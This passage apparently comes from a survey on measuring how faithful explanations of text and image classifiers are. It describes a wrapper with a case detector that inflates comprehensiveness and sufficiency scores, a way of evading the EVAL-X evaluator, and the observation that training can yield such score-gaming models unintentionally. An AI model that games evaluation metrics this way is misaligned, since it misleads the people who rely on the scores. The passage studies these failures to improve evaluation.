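2. Make two incomplete copies of each text, one with only the highlighted words and one with only the rest.
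3. Train a second network, the case detector, to recognise whether a text is complete, highlighted words only, or the remainder. For incomplete texts, it also learns which class the classifier had predicted.
4. Pass complete texts to the original classifier. For highlighted words alone, output 100% confidence in the predicted class. For the remainder, output 0%.

In the film-review example, comprehensiveness rises from 0.30 to 0.70, the maximum for a model that is 70% confident. The highlighted words and the prediction for the complete review do not change.

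The table gives comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, which cannot exceed 1, for film reviews (Movies) and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ).

| Explainer | Movies, original | Movies, wrapped | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

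Most of the gain came from comprehensiveness, which had more room to improve. On Movies, the original model's confidence was already 86% with only the highlighted words as input, but it was still 78% with those words removed. The wrapped scores fall short of 1 where the detector makes mistakes. The detector was 99.8% accurate for LIME on BoolQ, where the combined score reached the maximum. On two of the other three datasets, it misclassified some complete texts as incomplete, which lowered the classifier's F1 score by up to 1.5 points.

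On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the wrapper raised the combined score of random highlighting from −0.29 to 0.47. The best explainer without a wrapper scored 0.11, so anyone choosing between the two by score would have picked the random highlighting. The published tables repeat identical rows for different datasets in a few places, so some individual figures may be wrong, but the wrapper raised the combined score in every comparison.

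The claim that the explanations stay the same is most likely to hold for attention weights, because they are computed from the complete text alone. LIME runs the model on texts with words missing, so rerunning it on the wrapped model could produce different highlights.

### Training on incomplete text as a remedy

The wrapper works because a classifier's behaviour on incomplete text need not match its behaviour on complete text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a chosen kind of intervention, such as masking, within a set tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in that way or explicitly regularised for them.

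This requirement deals with accidental reactions to unfamiliar inputs. It would not clearly rule out the wrapper, because the case detector was also trained on incomplete texts. To exclude the wrapper, the definition would have to require that the model learned the original task on incomplete texts.

EVAL-X, an earlier remedy, uses a separate evaluator that learns to predict the correct label from randomly masked texts. A rationale's score is the evaluator's accuracy when it sees only the highlighted words. The method is meant to catch rationales that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one.

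Hsia and colleagues used a simple code to avoid detection by the evaluator. They took the classifier's prediction and highlighted the words in the text that are most typical of that class in the training data, ignoring how the classifier had reached its decision. On Movies, the evaluator was 84% accurate with ten such words and 92.4% accurate with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on complete reviews. The researchers counted a drop of more than 10% as detection, so the code was detected with one or five words but not with ten or more.

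Words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive, so the evaluator correctly identifies them as informative. But its output doesn't show whether the classifier used them.

### Whether a benchmark must survive optimisation

One defence of the scores is that nobody would build such a wrapper except to cheat, so a score may still be informative when researchers compare explainers on an ordinary model, even if an opponent could inflate it. This is consistent with Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", since the law applies only once the measure has become a target.

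Hsia and colleagues answer that a benchmark exists to be optimised, so raising its score within the rules is not mere gaming. ImageNet accuracy misses much of what people want from computer vision, but raising it still required real advances. They argue that raising a benchmark's score should require such advances, and that sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can be raised without them.

The defence is reasonable for someone who compares explainers on a fixed model and can't influence how that model reacts to missing words. It does not help anyone who trains on a surrogate for the scores, because training changes those reactions. Gradient descent can find a model that behaves like the wrapper even if nobody intends to cheat.

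Ordinary competition between systems may also make a score less informative. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied a public leaderboard for question-answering systems that cite supporting sentences. It ranks systems by how well their answers and cited sentences match human annotations, so it doesn't test faithfulness. They asked 75 people to rate the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones. Over successive 12-month windows of submissions, the correlation between the leaderboard score and the ratings fell from moderately positive to low and sometimes negative. This is suggestive evidence at best, because each window contains only a few of the ten submitted systems.

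### When pursuing a measure is useless or harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make the law precise. They write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They select the candidates with the highest M and calculate the correlation between M and G among those that remain. If it falls to zero, further selection is useless, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. If it becomes negative, further selection does harm, which they call a strong one. When the error is independent of the goal, the result depends on how common very large errors are:

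| Goal | Error | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation approaches zero extremely slowly |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The goal improves, then stays level |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back towards its original average |
| Power law with more extreme values than the error | Power law | The measure remains excellent |

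Under a power law, extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, and a candidate that needs a large error to pass the threshold m is likely to have an even larger one. If the error's density falls as ξ^(−β), the average measure among passing candidates with goal g is

m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

With β = 3.5 and a threshold of 3, passing candidates with a goal of 0 average 5.0 on the measure, while those with a goal of 1 average about 4.3, so the worst candidates now score highest.

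Even a high correlation offers limited protection when errors follow a power law. In that case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than about half of the candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is about 14%, and safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.99 would remain useful until selection reached roughly one candidate in 50 billion.

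These percentages cannot show when to stop training on an explanation score. Comprehensiveness never exceeds 1, so its errors cannot follow an unbounded power law, and gradient descent does not pick from a fixed set of random candidates. Independence is also a doubtful assumption, since the wrapper exists because someone searched for a large error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that, without independence, maximising the measure can make the goal infinitely bad, even if the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

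It still helps to distinguish useless score improvements from harmful ones. Wrapping one classifier is useless because it raises the score without changing the explanations. *Sparse but Wrong* describes a harmful case, in which sparse autoencoders with too few active latents lower their reconstruction error by mixing features.

### A model with three different best explanations

Researchers would face a problem even if nobody could inflate the scores, because common definitions of faithfulness order explanations differently. Shanklin and colleagues show where the definitions differ by writing each in the same form:

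faithfulness = A[ℓ(s(x), s(x′))]

Here s is the model's score for the output being explained, and x′ is an altered input to compare with x. The rule ℓ judges the model's response, and A combines the judgements over all the comparisons. The explanation can affect the choice of x′, the rule ℓ, or both. They fit eight existing scores into this form, including these five:

| Score | Altered input x′ | Judgement ℓ | Combination A |
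|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | s(x) − s(x′) | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency, sign reversed | Only the rationale kept | s(x′) − s(x) | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored, for several set sizes | s(x′) | Average |
| Infidelity, sign reversed | Random perturbation | −(actual change − predicted change)² | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random set of n features replaced | Actual change, paired with the summed attributions | Pearson's correlation |

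Their example is a model with four features, each either present or absent. With all four present, the score is 20. Removing one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. With only two present, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. The table compares three attributions, with k = 2 and infidelity measured by removing one feature at a time.

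| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does better on one score. The first perfectly describes the effect of removing each feature alone, but its top two features have almost no effect without the others. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

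The example also shows the limits of Guo and colleagues' theorem, which assumes an explainer whose summed attributions correlate as well as possible with the effects of removal, for every collection of feature sets. No attribution can meet that assumption here. The effects of removing single features require features 1 and 2 each to have a higher attribution than either feature 3 or feature 4. But removing features 3 and 4 together has an effect of 19, compared with 14 for features 1 and 2, so the two smaller attributions would need to have the larger sum.

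Shanklin and colleagues think the choice of definition should depend on the rationale's intended use, since a rationale may be meant to show either that the prediction depends on its words or that its words are enough to support the prediction. They apply this to the notices in which US lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a version of the Shapley value.

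Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice that lists the top two factors names the missed payments and the enquiries. But correcting either of the other two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use contained an error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

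Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also miss factors that matter. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so both score zero. A surrogate could match either ranking exactly and still produce notices that omit a reason the applicant needs.

### Training directly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness

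Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, train a text classifier together with a second network, the extractor, that scores words for the rationale. They replace the probabilities in both scores with cross-entropy on the correct label, written here as CE:

comprehensiveness loss = max(−m, CE(x) − CE(x without r)) + m

sufficiency loss = max(−m, CE(r alone) − CE(x)) + m

The margin m stops the model from lowering the loss indefinitely by getting worse on the remaining words. If the correct label's probability falls from 0.7 to 0.4 when the rationale is removed, cross-entropy rises by 0.56. With a margin of 1, the comprehensiveness loss is then 0.44, and the loss reaches zero once cross-entropy rises by 1.

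Selecting the top words has no useful gradient, so the two losses cannot train a separate extractor. They train the classifier to respond to missing words in the way the current rationale implies, while the extractor learns from rationales marked by people. In another version, the two networks share most of their layers, and all the losses update those layers. In both versions, the comprehensiveness loss rewards the classifier for losing confidence when the highlighted words are missing, as the wrapper does.

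The table gives results for classifying the sentiment of short film reviews. In the first four rows, the rationales came from a fixed source and only the classifier was trained on the two losses. The last column gives the area under a precision-recall curve, which measures agreement with human rationales.

| Source of the rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
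| Random words | 0.171 | 0.327 | 45 |
| Human rationales | 0.232 | 0.249 | 100 |
| Human rationales, inverted | 0.242 | 0.357 | 20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 48 |
| Separate extractor, also trained on human rationales | 0.319 | 0.167 | 86 |

Comprehensiveness was about the same whether the classifier trained with the words people had marked or the words they had left out. This suggests that training can make a classifier depend on almost any set of words, at least by this measure. Sufficiency was harder to satisfy with the wrong words. With Integrated Gradients, both scores were much better than with random words, but agreement with people was only three points higher.

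The extractor was trained on human rationales, so its score of 86 is not independent evidence. Chan and colleagues also report that people found its rationales more plausible than those of other methods, and that its faithfulness carried over to unseen datasets and tasks. But they measured faithfulness only by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so these results are evidence that the scores transfer, but little evidence that the metrics are valid. The ExpO user study was a stronger test, because people had to use the explanations to reach a target.

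*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021) reports similar gains for a model that predicts which rights a case before the European Court of Human Rights concerns. The model learned to select paragraphs under several constraints. Keeping only the selected paragraphs barely lowered the model's probabilities, while deleting them lowered the probabilities by 20%. However, the model's representation of each paragraph probably contained information from the others, so keeping or deleting a paragraph did not fully isolate the effect of its contents.

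### Better models without more faithful explanations

The clearest independent tests come from images. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to recognise the clothing. They also added shortcuts that matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images: a coloured patch in a corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with four extra objectives, each using the clothing's outline as the correct rationale:

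- **Sufficiency:** classify the image correctly when only the clothing is visible.
- **Uncertainty:** give every class the same probability when the clothing is covered.
- **Invariance:** keep the input-gradient attribution inside the outline.
- **Alignment:** raise the cosine similarity between the attribution and the outline.

The first two resemble training on sufficiency and comprehensiveness with a fixed rationale. The other two train the explanation itself.

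To see whether the networks had stopped using the shortcuts, Dembinsky and colleagues tested them on images where the shortcut no longer matched the class, and compared accuracy on the clothing alone with accuracy on the shortcut alone. The sufficiency objective gave the clearest improvements in both tests, mainly for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, while the uncertainty objective rarely helped. Removing everything outside the outline removes patches and backgrounds but leaves a tint on the clothing.

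Invariance and alignment, the objectives that train the explanation, raised the share of the attribution inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points, compared with up to 4.8 for the objectives that changed the training images. All the accuracy gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose each objective's strength by accuracy on the same test images.

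How much the heat maps improved also depended on the explainer. Training used input gradients, and the gains carried over well to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients but only weakly to LIME, SHAP and occlusion (which covers patches of the image and measures the effect). If the networks had mainly changed which pixels they used, the explainers that test the effect of removing pixels should have shown the change too.

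The fidelity score removes pixels in order of importance, then in the reverse order, and compares how long the prediction holds, giving the most weight to the early steps. Fidelity rose in some settings and fell in others. On images with strongly correlated backgrounds, the sufficiency objective made the ResNet rely more on the clothing and improved its accuracy when the shortcut was absent, but fidelity fell for all six explainers.

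An explanation can be very faithful to a network that relies on a coloured patch if the heat map marks the patch and removing the patch changes the prediction. When Dembinsky and colleagues combined all four objectives on images with strongly correlated patches, the ResNet relied more on the clothing and the heat maps shifted towards it, but fidelity fell. They think the heat maps shifted further than the network's reliance did, so the explanations looked right even though the network still partly used the patch.
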